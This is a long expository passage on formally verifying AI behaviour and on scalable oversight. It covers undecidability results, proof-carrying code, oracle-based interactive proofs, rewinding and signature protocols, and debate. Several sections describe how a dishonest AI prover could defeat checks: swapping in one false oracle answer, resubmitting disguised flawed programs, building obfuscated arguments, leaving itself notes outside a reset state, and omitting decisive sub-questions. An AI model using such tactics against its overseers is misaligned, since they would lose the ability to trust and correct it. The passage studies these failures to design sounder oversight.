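How many programs a careful verifier must reject is an empirical question, and the search for "busy beavers" offers some evidence. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that runs longest before halting among those with a given number of states. To identify it, researchers must prove that every machine that runs longer never halts. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, used this problem to illustrate how hard containment is, noting that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever but had not been proved to do so.

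An online collaboration has since settled all of them. Blanchard and colleagues enumerated 181,385,789 five-state machines and used the proof assistant Coq to prove whether each one halts. General methods handled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

Six-state machines are harder to decide. According to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, 608 remained undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. One machine, Antihydra, halts only if a simple repeated calculation ever meets a certain condition, and mathematicians have no general method for such questions. AI systems now supply some of the missing proofs. On 3 November, according to bbchallenge, a contributor confirmed AI-assisted proofs for 22 machines with two states and five symbols, leaving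 37 of that kind undecided.

These results suggest that proofs about very large numbers of programs are possible despite undecidability, but also that the hard cases begin at very small sizes. However, engineers can design programs to be understandable, which nobody did for these machines.

### Self-modification and the regress of verifiers

An AI that rewrites its own code also raises the question of whether its next version will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can answer it. The paper starts from Rice's and Gödel's theorems and then considers finite hardware. Exhaustive search can check one fixed finite system, though it may require an infeasible amount of computation. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every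 finite structure, so no general method can certify safety across all possible hardware configurations.

The paper then represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. Whether a program keeps its safety status under the rule is a property of its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies again, and no algorithm can decide this for every starting program. The paper's result assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program which never produces output counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor.

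An individual system can keep changing its behaviour and remain provably safe, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the behaviour stops changing. Suppose that "safe" means "always gives an answer", and that each new version of a program first computes the old version's answer to input 0. If that answer is 0, the new version runs forever. Otherwise it gives the old version's answer to the actual input, plus one. This rule satisfies the theorem's assumptions because it makes a safe program, one that always answers 0, unsafe. But a program that always answers 1 becomes one that always answers 2, then 3, and so on. Its behaviour changes with every version, and a one-line induction proves that every version is safe.

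The paper also considers having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. It argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, so its reliability is just as undecidable. Any finite chain of supervisors therefore leaves the last one unchecked.

The regress assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself under a rule that could make it fail, but a supervisor can be a fixed program. It also assumes that a supervisor weaker than the AI sees only the AI's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. An AI can then behave well on those inputs and badly elsewhere, which is a serious problem for testing. A proof checker, however, reads the code and a proof that covers all inputs. As with factoring, the checker can be far weaker than the prover. Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof by running several Lean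 proof checkers on it, and none of those programs could have found the proof. People still have to trust the checkers and the hardware, but these are fixed and open to inspection, so the regress can end there.

### Finite memory and limited time

Real computers have finite memory, so Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to them. A program with M bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^M states. If it is still running after 2^M steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Halting is therefore decidable for such programs, but deciding it is seldom feasible, because even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

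If the program's memory is limited, such claims are back in PSPACE, with complexity measured in terms of M. A single prover could therefore convince a weak verifier that the program never does X, but only in principle, because the honest prover would have to do an exponential amount of work.

A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations always halts. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, note that if the network's input has L bits, a computer could test it on all 2^L possible inputs, so checking its behaviour is again decidable but intractable. Cleverer methods also face limits in the worst case. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites proofs that checking simple properties is NP-complete for a common kind of neural network and EXPSPACE-complete for one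 idealised kind of transformer, the design behind most language models. For the transformer problem, no single prover can convince a weak verifier of every true claim. As Großmann says, these results do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to check.

A time limit helps with some claims more than others. A timer that switches a program off after an hour guarantees that it halts, whatever its code. Someone can find out whether the program will do X within that hour on a known input by running a copy in isolation. If the input is unknown, the check has to cover every input the program might receive.

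### Asking for another program

The halting problem also shows that checking can be harder than producing. Writing a program that halts is easy, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

The verifier doesn't have to accept a program whose behavior it can't determine. If the task is to supply a program that halts, and the prover submits one that searches for a contradiction in set theory, the verifier can reject it and ask for another. A prover who knows why a program halts can usually choose one that halts for an easily stated reason, such as a loop that runs exactly ten times. Undecidability then only limits which programs the verifier can accept.

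But a dishonest prover can look for programs that only seem easy to understand. Asking for another program may even help such a prover by giving it another attempt. If a reviewer judges by appearance and misses 1 percent of cleverly disguised flaws, a prover who submits 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one past the reviewer. The verifier can safely ask again only if its rule for accepting programs is sound.

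Proof-carrying code can supply such a rule. The producer sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys a stated policy. The receiver checks the proof against that exact program and runs the program only if the proof is valid. Repeated attempts do not help a dishonest producer, because no valid proof exists for a program that breaks the policy. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses this design and notes that it prevents the AI from taking safe actions whose proofs are too long. Under the same rule, a self-modifying system would need a proof for every new version before that version replaced the old one.

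A proof about what an AI does need not cover its reasoning. Suppose every payment an AI agent makes must pass through a small program that keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would take the total above $100. The total starts at zero, and no accepted payment can take it past the limit, so it never exceeds $100 however long the agent runs. This short proof holds for any agent whose payments go through the program, including one that nobody understands.

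Melo and colleagues suggest a similar construction for a model's outputs. A judge program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a default that is certain to pass. If the model and the judge always halt, every output that leaves the system passes the judge's check. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want.

### The code and the world

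The proof about the $100 limit concerns a number in the gate's memory. It does not cover whether the agent can persuade an employee to pay from another account, or whether a supplier will add a charge later. A designer can add assumptions about these things to the proof, but the checker can only test whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, not whether they are true.

In Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, harm is an explicit instruction in the program. In practice, the same action may be harmless in one situation and harmful in another. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind. Given everything known at the time, the work may be harmless, but if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, the same capability could help someone do harm. No analysis of the code could reveal this, because it depends on a fact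 about biology that may not yet exist.

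## Checks that depend on human judgment or physical experiment

No calculation settles whether a lawyer would accept a clause or whether a new molecule is toxic. To include such checks in a proof system, theorists treat the lawyer or the laboratory test as an oracle, which a program can query but not inspect. They assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. They also define its answers as correct, so the model does not cover people whose judgments are systematically wrong.

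### Why sum-check needs answers that do not exist

In the last step of the sum-check protocol, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at a random point of a finite field. If the formula contains an oracle, the verifier also needs the oracle's answer at that point.

Suppose a physician decides who may work at heights from two facts about each worker. Let x be 1 if the worker has dizzy spells and 0 if not, and let y record a heart condition in the same way. The physician approves only workers with neither, so the polynomial (1 − x)(1 − y) equals 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. At x = 10 and y = 7 its value modulo 101 is 54, but the physician cannot supply this number, because x and y are always 0 or 1 for a worker.

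The verifier could work out the value, but only from all four verdicts. If the physician also approved workers with both conditions, the polynomial would gain the term xy, changing its value at the same point to 23. With 100 yes-or-no facts about each worker, the verifier would need 2¹⁰⁰ verdicts. Laboratory tests have the same limitation, because they measure real samples and most points of the field don't correspond to any sample.

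No protocol can avoid this for every oracle. In 1994 Richard Chang, Oded Goldreich, Johan Håstad and four colleagues studied a random oracle, whose answer to each question is set by a coin toss and never changes. They proved that, with probability 1, some problem has no interactive proof even though a machine with polynomial memory and access to the oracle can solve it.

One such problem is deciding whether the oracle answers "yes" to an even number of the 2ⁿ n-bit questions. A machine can solve it by asking every question and storing only whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd or even. Changing any single answer changes the correct verdict, but a verifier with time for only polynomially many questions will almost certainly miss the change. A dishonest prover can therefore behave exactly as an honest prover would if that one answer were different.

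### The relativization heuristic

A theorem relativizes if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Neither does MIP = NEXP, so isolating two provers from each other does not remove this limitation.

AISI's alignment team proposes that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because the verifiers in AI oversight are often people. Although a person can answer questions, nobody can rewrite a person as a formula and evaluate that formula at points of a finite field.

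The team calls this a heuristic, partly because it has not defined what counts as a non-relativizing result, and it would welcome a useful exception. The heuristic also covers only settings where the judge is something like a human. Ordinary proof systems still work where an ordinary program can act as the verifier. A protocol can also relativize and still fail, because a shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not of the AI's. Debate relativizes, but it needs a second AI that argues honestly.

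### A verdict that depends on every answer

The 1994 theorem concerns provers with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers usually settle for less, and ask only that a protocol be sound against provers who cannot break a code. For computations without an oracle this helps enormously, and a verifier can check t steps of work in time that grows only with a power of log t. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no such protocol works for every computation that consults a random oracle. (ROM stands for "random oracle model".)

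For any reasonable time limit t, one can construct a computation of about t steps that requires the verifier to ask the oracle a number of questions proportional to t, roughly as many as running the computation without a prover would take. More rounds, longer messages or more time for calculation do not help, even if the protocol may accept false claims a third of the time and reject true ones a third of the time.

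*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a company that trains a language model to write long legal contracts, where a contract is correct only if a human would approve every passage. Paying a lawyer to read the whole contract would cost too much for a single training label.

Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, a lawyer would reject one of them, and the AI claims the lawyer would approve them all. The AI sends the same messages an honest AI would send if the bad clause were fine, so the verifier can detect the false claim only by asking the lawyer about that clause. Asking about 100 random clauses misses it 90 percent of the time, and finding it with 99 percent probability takes about 990 questions. Even a protocol that may reject a third of good contracts and accept a third of bad ones needs at least 334 questions.

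The AI can cheat in this way by running the honest procedure and substituting one answer, which takes almost no extra computing power and no extra questions to the oracle. The proof by Barbara and colleagues uses the same trick, so their theorem holds even against provers too weak to break any code.

They also prove a theorem about claims that something exists, such as a molecule that passes a long series of tests. If the molecule's description and the number of tests both grow in proportion to t, the prover's messages must also grow in proportion to t, even if the verifier can ask far more than t questions.

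The theorem shows that a protocol with one prover and few questions needs an assumption about the computation or the oracle, and researchers proposed several such assumptions in 2026. It does not show that every check involving a lawyer takes a lot of work, because a lawyer usually judges similar clauses alike, while a random oracle's answers have no pattern.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

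Chen and colleagues assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are false. If a false answer changes the follow-up questions, only the false answer itself counts towards the fraction.

Suppose at least 5 percent of the answers must be false to change the output. If the verifier checks one answer at random, it misses the false ones with probability at most 0.95. With 90 random checks, it misses them every time with probability at most 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 percent. Ninety checks are enough whether the computation involves a thousand questions or a million. But in the 1,000-clause contract, one false answer changes the verdict, and 90 checks miss it 91 percent of the time.

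Random checks work only if the prover cannot change its answers after it learns which ones the verifier will check. The verifier also has to know that the output follows from the answers. One of the protocols by Chen and colleagues secures both with cryptography:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It computes a short fingerprint of the list, called the root of a hash tree, and sends it to the verifier. The prover can later reveal any entry and prove that it belongs to the list, but it cannot alter an entry without breaking the hash function.
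3. The prover shows that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output. With the answers written down, this is an ordinary computation without an oracle, so a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 can check it cheaply.
4. The verifier picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

Chen and colleagues also give a version without cryptography, which is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. It saves questions to the oracle but takes the verifier more time. The verifier's running time grows with the depth of the computation multiplied by the number of false answers needed to change the output, which is 50,000 for a computation with a million questions and a 5 percent tolerance. If later questions depend on earlier answers, both the time and the number of questions grow with the number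 of levels of dependence.

In these proofs the honest prover can ask the oracle every question. If the oracle is a busy lawyer, the AI has to predict most of the answers, and some predictions will be wrong. An honest AI that mispredicts 1 percent of them passes 90 checks without a mismatch only about 40 percent of the time. The verifier can allow for this by making more checks and tolerating a few mismatches. Suppose it makes 300 checks, so that the lawyer answers 300 questions instead of a million, and allows up to eight mismatches. The verifier then wrongly rejects this AI less than 1 percent of the time and accepts a list with 5 percent false answers less than 4 percent of the time.

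It is an open question how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgment should be robust, since people make mistakes and an output that depends on every answer would mean little. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people.

A majority vote guards against occasional mistakes but protects little against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. If five lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses, three false answers about the same clause can still change the verdict. That is 0.06 percent of the 5,000 answers, less than the 0.1 percent needed with a single lawyer. It would help to accept any contract in which the lawyers approve 90 percent of the clauses. A few false answers then wouldn't change the verdict on contracts well above or below the threshold, but a contract with one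 ruinous clause would pass.

### Oracles that are polynomials

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for computations that are not robust. The verifier asks the oracle only one question, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at any point of a finite field.

The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F. G(1) is the first question in the computation, G(2) is the second, and so on, and F gives the corresponding answers. If the prover is honest, F(z) equals the oracle's answer to G(z) at every point z, including points that don't correspond to any question in the computation. The prover shows that these questions and answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks a random point u, asks the oracle G(u), and checks that the answer equals F(u).

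A single false answer makes F differ from the correct polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere. For 1,000 questions and an oracle of degree 10, F and the correct polynomial agree at no more than 10,000 points. In a field of 2⁴⁰ elements, about a trillion, they agree at a random point with probability below one in 100 million. A low-degree oracle therefore rules out the trick behind the impossibility theorem, because nobody can change one answer without changing others.

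This requirement excludes physicians and laboratory tests, which have no values between the real cases. Databases are better candidates, because a standard construction extends any table of zeros and ones to a polynomial of low degree. But someone the verifier trusts must compute the polynomial's value at the random point, and this generally requires reading the whole table, as in the physician example. A trusted archive could do this for a fixed snapshot of the web. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn. The verifier would then check answers against the model and would not notice the model's errors.

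### Signed answers

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, modify the oracle so that it returns each answer with a digital signature on the question and answer together. Anyone with the oracle's public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one.

The prover runs the computation, collects the signed answers, and gives the verifier a short proof that it holds a list of validly signed answers that leads to the claimed output. The verifier does not query the oracle. The protocol works for every computation, including the contract in which one wrong judgment changes the verdict, because the prover cannot forge the signature on a false answer.

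In exchange, the verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret. The signer could be a physician, a laboratory or secure hardware that runs a model. Soundness also depends on hash functions that the prover cannot break.

Signatures do not reduce the oracle's work. A lawyer still has to judge all 1,000 clauses, because an AI cannot use a predicted answer in place of a signed one. The method is most useful when many verifiers rely on the same judgments, or when the verifier cannot ask the oracle directly.

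Confidentiality can prevent a verifier from consulting a human judge or running an experiment. For example, a drug company may want to convince a partner that a secret molecule passes certain tests. To run the tests itself, the partner would need a sample, and analysing the sample would reveal the molecule's structure. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this conflict has no general solution without signatures, because for some computations with a random oracle, every sound protocol lets the verifier learn the secret. This is true even if the verifier is allowed as much time as the full computation takes, and it also holds for debate. With signatures, the laboratory certifies its results once, and the partner can check the claim without learning the structure.

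### Rewinding the prover

In the hash-tree protocol, the fingerprint stops the prover from adapting its answers to the verifier's questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same by resetting the prover. If an AI model runs on a machine that the verifier controls, the verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot make its answers fit together. Resetting therefore serves the same purpose as keeping provers isolated from one another when a verifier questions several.

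The computation must again be robust. The prover records every oracle answer and every intermediate result, and encodes the record so that any two valid encodings differ in many places. The prover keeps the encoded record, and the verifier requests only a few entries, restoring the prover's state before each request. The verifier uses these entries to check that the record leads to the claimed output. It then compares a random sample of the recorded oracle answers with the oracle's real answers.

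The protocol uses no cryptography and is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI is casting doubt on cryptographic assumptions. They cite AI's recent results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They also cite an algorithm, valid if those results are correct, for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty protects much of today's encrypted traffic. Their method also takes less work, with the honest prover's effort growing only in proportion to the size of the computation. After a one-time preparation, the verifier's effort depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on the error tolerance.

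This all requires a reset to erase everything the prover has learned. If the model can write to a file outside the saved state, it can leave itself a note about earlier questions, and soundness fails. Soundness would also fail if an agent could send an email or leave a message for another agent during the check.

Guan and colleagues measured how much work the protocol takes on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that identifies the digit from only six pixels of an image, with 59.4 percent accuracy. Each computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and output whether a majority voted for a given digit. For a typical image, about 31 percent of the answers had to be false to change the output. At that rate, about 77 random checks are enough to bring the probability of missing every false answer below one in a trillion.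 This number agrees with how many questions the verifier needed. The table gives median results, with times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

| Views in the computation | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| About 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

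At the largest size, the verifier looked up 840,000 times fewer classifier answers than the computation did, but it saved time only above about seven million views. This comparison understates how useful the protocol can be, because the answers were already in a table and looking one up took less than a nanosecond. If each answer required a run of a large model or an hour of an expert's time, the protocol would save time at much smaller sizes.

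Guan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and state several limits. They selected 50 images for which the computation was robust at the smallest size, so the results do not show how common robustness is. They chose the views at random, whereas in an earlier debate experiment with the same type of classifier, two AI agents chose the pixels to win an argument. They also did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, although a real model's state must be copied each time it is restored.

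The paper also mentions that the verifier could estimate a majority vote without a prover by sampling about 80 views. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test computations did neither. The experiment therefore measures how much work the protocol takes on a task that did not need it.

### Tasks without a description

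All these protocols require someone to specify the computation before the check begins, including which questions go to the oracle, how later questions depend on earlier answers and how the answers determine the output. The verifier needs this specification, though it may be too weak to carry out the steps itself.

For a contract, such a description could be a list of clauses and a rule that the lawyer must approve each one. Writing one is much harder when the question is whether a merger is wise or which research programme will lead to a new treatment. Chen and colleagues list this case, in which people want to train an AI on a task they do not know how to do themselves, as an open problem.

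The AI could propose its own description, for example by breaking the merger decision into 10,000 smaller questions. The verifier could then use any suitable protocol to check that the recommendation follows from the answers, but it would still have to judge whether the questions are the right ones and whether the rule for combining the answers is sound. A dishonest AI could leave out a question whose answer would change the recommendation, and checking the other answers would not reveal the omission.

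## Debate between two AI systems and the arguments it cannot settle

If an AI claims that a lawyer would approve all 1,000 clauses of a contract, a verifier working alone has to search for the one bad clause. Debate gives that job to a second AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proponent defends an answer and the challenger disputes it. A challenger that can predict the lawyer's opinions can name the bad clause, so the lawyer has to read only that one.

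### Why debate works with any oracle

Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play optimally, a judge working in polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. Unlike the one-prover protocol for PSPACE, debate needs no polynomials, so the theorem DEBATE = PSPACE relativizes.

Debate can settle whether a random oracle answers "yes" to an even number of the 2ⁿ possible questions, which a single prover cannot do. Suppose there are eight questions and the answers are yes, no, no, yes, yes, no, yes, no. Four answers are "yes", so the number is even, but a dishonest proponent claims that it is odd.

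1. The proponent splits the questions into halves and claims an odd number of "yes" answers in the first four and an even number in the last four. Both halves really contain two, so the challenger disputes the claim about the first four.
2. The proponent splits those four into pairs and claims an odd number for questions 1 and 2 and an even number for questions 3 and 4. Each pair really contains one "yes", so the challenger disputes the claim about questions 3 and 4.
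3. To defend "even", the proponent claims that both answers are "no". The challenger disputes question 4. The judge puts it to the oracle, which answers "yes", and the proponent loses.

If the total is false, the claim about at least one of the halves must also be false, so a challenger that knows the true counts can trace the error down to a single question. With 2¹⁰⁰ questions, this takes 100 rounds, and the judge consults the oracle only once.

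The same method works for any computation that needs only polynomial memory. The proponent states what the memory contains halfway through, and the challenger picks the half that it disputes. After 100 rounds, a dispute over 2¹⁰⁰ steps has shrunk to one step, which the judge can check. Debate cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, for the same reason that interaction with a single prover cannot.

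### Cross-examination

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters often made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The team's remedy, cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it cannot adapt its answer to it. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself in front of the judge.

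Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, where a solution may be too long for anyone to write down. The challenger can ask separate copies of the proponent for different entries of the solution. If all the copies answer from one fixed solution and it is wrong, a few of its entries break a rule, and the challenger asks for those. If the copies don't answer from a fixed solution, the challenger can show the judge two answers that conflict. Either way, the judge reads only a few entries. A verifier that questions isolated provers has no opponent to point out the error.

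The OpenAI team could not save a copy of a human debater, so they had to approximate one, for example by using teams of two. Copying an AI model only requires saving its state, as in the rewinding protocol.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to reach the right verdict. It describes a computation as a circuit of s gates, each combining two bits into one. The proponent writes down the value of every gate, and the challenger then names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs.

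In a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) bits for the gate's number and three more for the values of the gate and its two inputs. For a million gates, the total is about 23 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem in PSPACE, a debate's judge needs only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input in bits. No protocol can do much better, because the judge needs at least log₂(n) bits for any problem whose answer depends on the whole input.

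The debate model gives both debaters unlimited computing power. This hardly matters for a circuit with a million gates, since any laptop can evaluate the circuit and find a false value. But for the hardest problems in PSPACE, the debaters may have to know the outcome of exponentially long computations. The judge's 23 bits therefore don't measure how much work the challenger has to do to find the error.

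### Obfuscated arguments

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Testing whether 8,051 is prime is a small example. If p is an odd prime, 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. But 2^8050 leaves a remainder of 2,274 when divided by 8,051, so 8,051 is not prime. The calculation takes only a dozen squarings and a few doublings, and it does not reveal the factors, 83 and 97.

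Suppose a dishonest proponent claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were not prime, it would have a factor from 2 to 89, so the proponent claims separately that no number from 2 to 45 divides it and that no number from 46 to 89 does. The second claim is false because 83 divides 8,051. To dispute the false claim in every round, the challenger has to know where the factor is.

That is easy for 8,051, but not for RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes set as a public challenge. A similar test quickly shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Repeatedly halving the range of possible factors until one is left takes about a thousand rounds, and a challenger that guesses in every round has roughly a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of reaching the mistake. The proponent therefore wins, although the test shows both debaters that its answer is false.

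Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this an obfuscated argument. They don't expect the factoring example to fool a judge, because the challenger could explain the test and point out that finding factors is much harder. But the same tactic worked when people debated physics puzzles, and Barnes and Christiano saw no obvious way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones in those debates.

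Their method for building such an argument starts with an answer that may be false. The debater supports it with a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After ten such sub-claims, a debater with a wrong answer can expect about five to be false, but neither the debater nor the opponent knows which.

An honest argument can also be long, with every step essential. Whether a complicated argument is honest or obfuscated, one debater defends it while the other insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. If the judge requires the challenger to show the mistake, obfuscated arguments win, but if the judge accepts a general suspicion, a dishonest challenger can defeat honest arguments.

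Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the verifier may make random choices. This is far less than PSPACE or NEXP. They also point out that long experience may justify an expert's 90 percent confidence in a claim even when the expert has no argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check step by step.

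One way to avoid the problem is to stop splitting arguments. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which the proponent writes out the whole argument down to steps that a human could judge. An honest challenger can then check every step with a feasible amount of work. But under this protocol, an AI that changes a large program would have to explain in advance how and why every piece of the code works.

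### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer require the challenger to find the mistake. The challenger becomes an estimator, which only says how likely each claim is to be true. The proponent, here called the prover, has to show that these estimates are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

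1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely each answer is to be correct. The prover's opening reward grows with the probability that the estimator gives to the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's current figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. The protocol draws one combination at random according to these probabilities and works out whether it makes the original claim true.
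4. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the opposite direction. The estimator's score is the reverse.
5. The prover picks a sub-claim for the next round, where the stakes are higher. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

Suppose a prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can determine that the number is not prime but cannot locate its smaller factor, so it states that exactly one range contains a factor, with all ten equally likely. Each sub-claim that a particular range contains no factor then has a 90 percent chance of being true. Yet every random draw from the estimator's distribution includes one range with a factor, which implies that the number is not prime and agrees with the estimator's initial estimate.

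The prover can now pick a range and bet that 90 percent is too low. If it picks blindly and the truth about that range is revealed, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. To gain on average, it would have to know something about where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover, on average over the questions, from profiting from wrong answers. The estimator doesn't need much more computation than the prover, but the bound on that computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. With ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion. The proof's method for constructing the estimator also requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it in practice, and training has to find a good estimator some other way.

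Completeness is harder to achieve. Suppose an honest prover supports a true claim with ten true sub-claims, all essential. A dishonest estimator can again state that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each of the ten is equally likely to be the false one. Its estimate for the whole claim is then completely wrong, but its estimate for each sub-claim is off by only 0.1, so the prover has little to win. The estimator gave the same estimates in the factoring example, where they were reasonable.

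The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ times ε, however the errors are correlated. In the argument with ten essential sub-claims, ρ is 10, because if each sub-claim is wrong with probability 0.1 and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is certain to change.

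An honest prover that can answer every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable argument of depth d earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/256 of the stake in the final round. If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects even a true claim. Soundness does not depend on stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper as authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

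### Fractional block sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Its guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. In each round, the proponent lists the sub-claims, says which are true, and shows that a rule agreed in advance leads from them to its answer. The challenger can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors. If the objection is correct, the proponent loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a sub-claim at random for the next round, and a human judges the claim that remains at the end.

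To measure sensitivity, the challenger gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. The challenger then picks one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the proponent's conclusion is wrong, the false sub-claims have a total weight of at least 1, so the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

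Suppose a claim counts as established if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and the proponent says 66 do. If the claim is not established, at least 17 of the 66 must be unsound or fail to support it, because otherwise the number would still be 50 or more. A weight of 1/17 for each of the 66 papers is therefore enough, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 4. In that case, checking one of the 66 papers at random exposes the proponent at least one time in four.

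If the proponent says 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper among those 50 can overturn the conclusion. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. Picking one of them at random may have only a 2 percent chance of finding the bad paper.

Sensitivities multiply when each sub-claim rests on 99 further sub-claims. The arguments in the table have three such levels, so each ends in 99³ = 970,299 separate questions for a human.

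| Support at each level | Sensitivity | Debates needed, on average, to catch a false claim once |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99, with 50 needed | About 4 | Up to about 64 |
| 50 of 99, with 50 needed | 50 | Up to 125,000 |
| 99 of 99, with all needed | 99 | Up to 970,299 |

The human answers one question per debate. With a sensitivity of 4, fewer than 300 debates are enough to bring the chance of missing a false claim below 1 percent.

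The challenger needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but it doesn't need to know which of them are false, so the proponent gains nothing by hiding a mistake. Each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Robust computations also have low sensitivity. For example, if at least 5 percent of the answers must be false to change the output, the sensitivity is at most 20.

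Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Suppose that every step at all d levels of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. A protocol that is right at least two thirds of the time then needs at least ρ^d/3 human judgments. For three levels of 99 sub-claims, all of them essential, the minimum is 323,433 judgments. The bound holds even if an honest challenger works with the judge and both can see the whole argument.

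The proof assumes that the questions at the ends of the argument are all different. It also treats human judgment as a black box, so the challenger and the judge can learn an answer only by asking for it. Under these assumptions, debate offers no substantial saving on tasks where the only known arguments combine many human judgments and a single mistake reverses the conclusion. One example is reviewing a long contract in which one clause could ruin the client. A single mistake can also invalidate a mathematical proof, but a program can check the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

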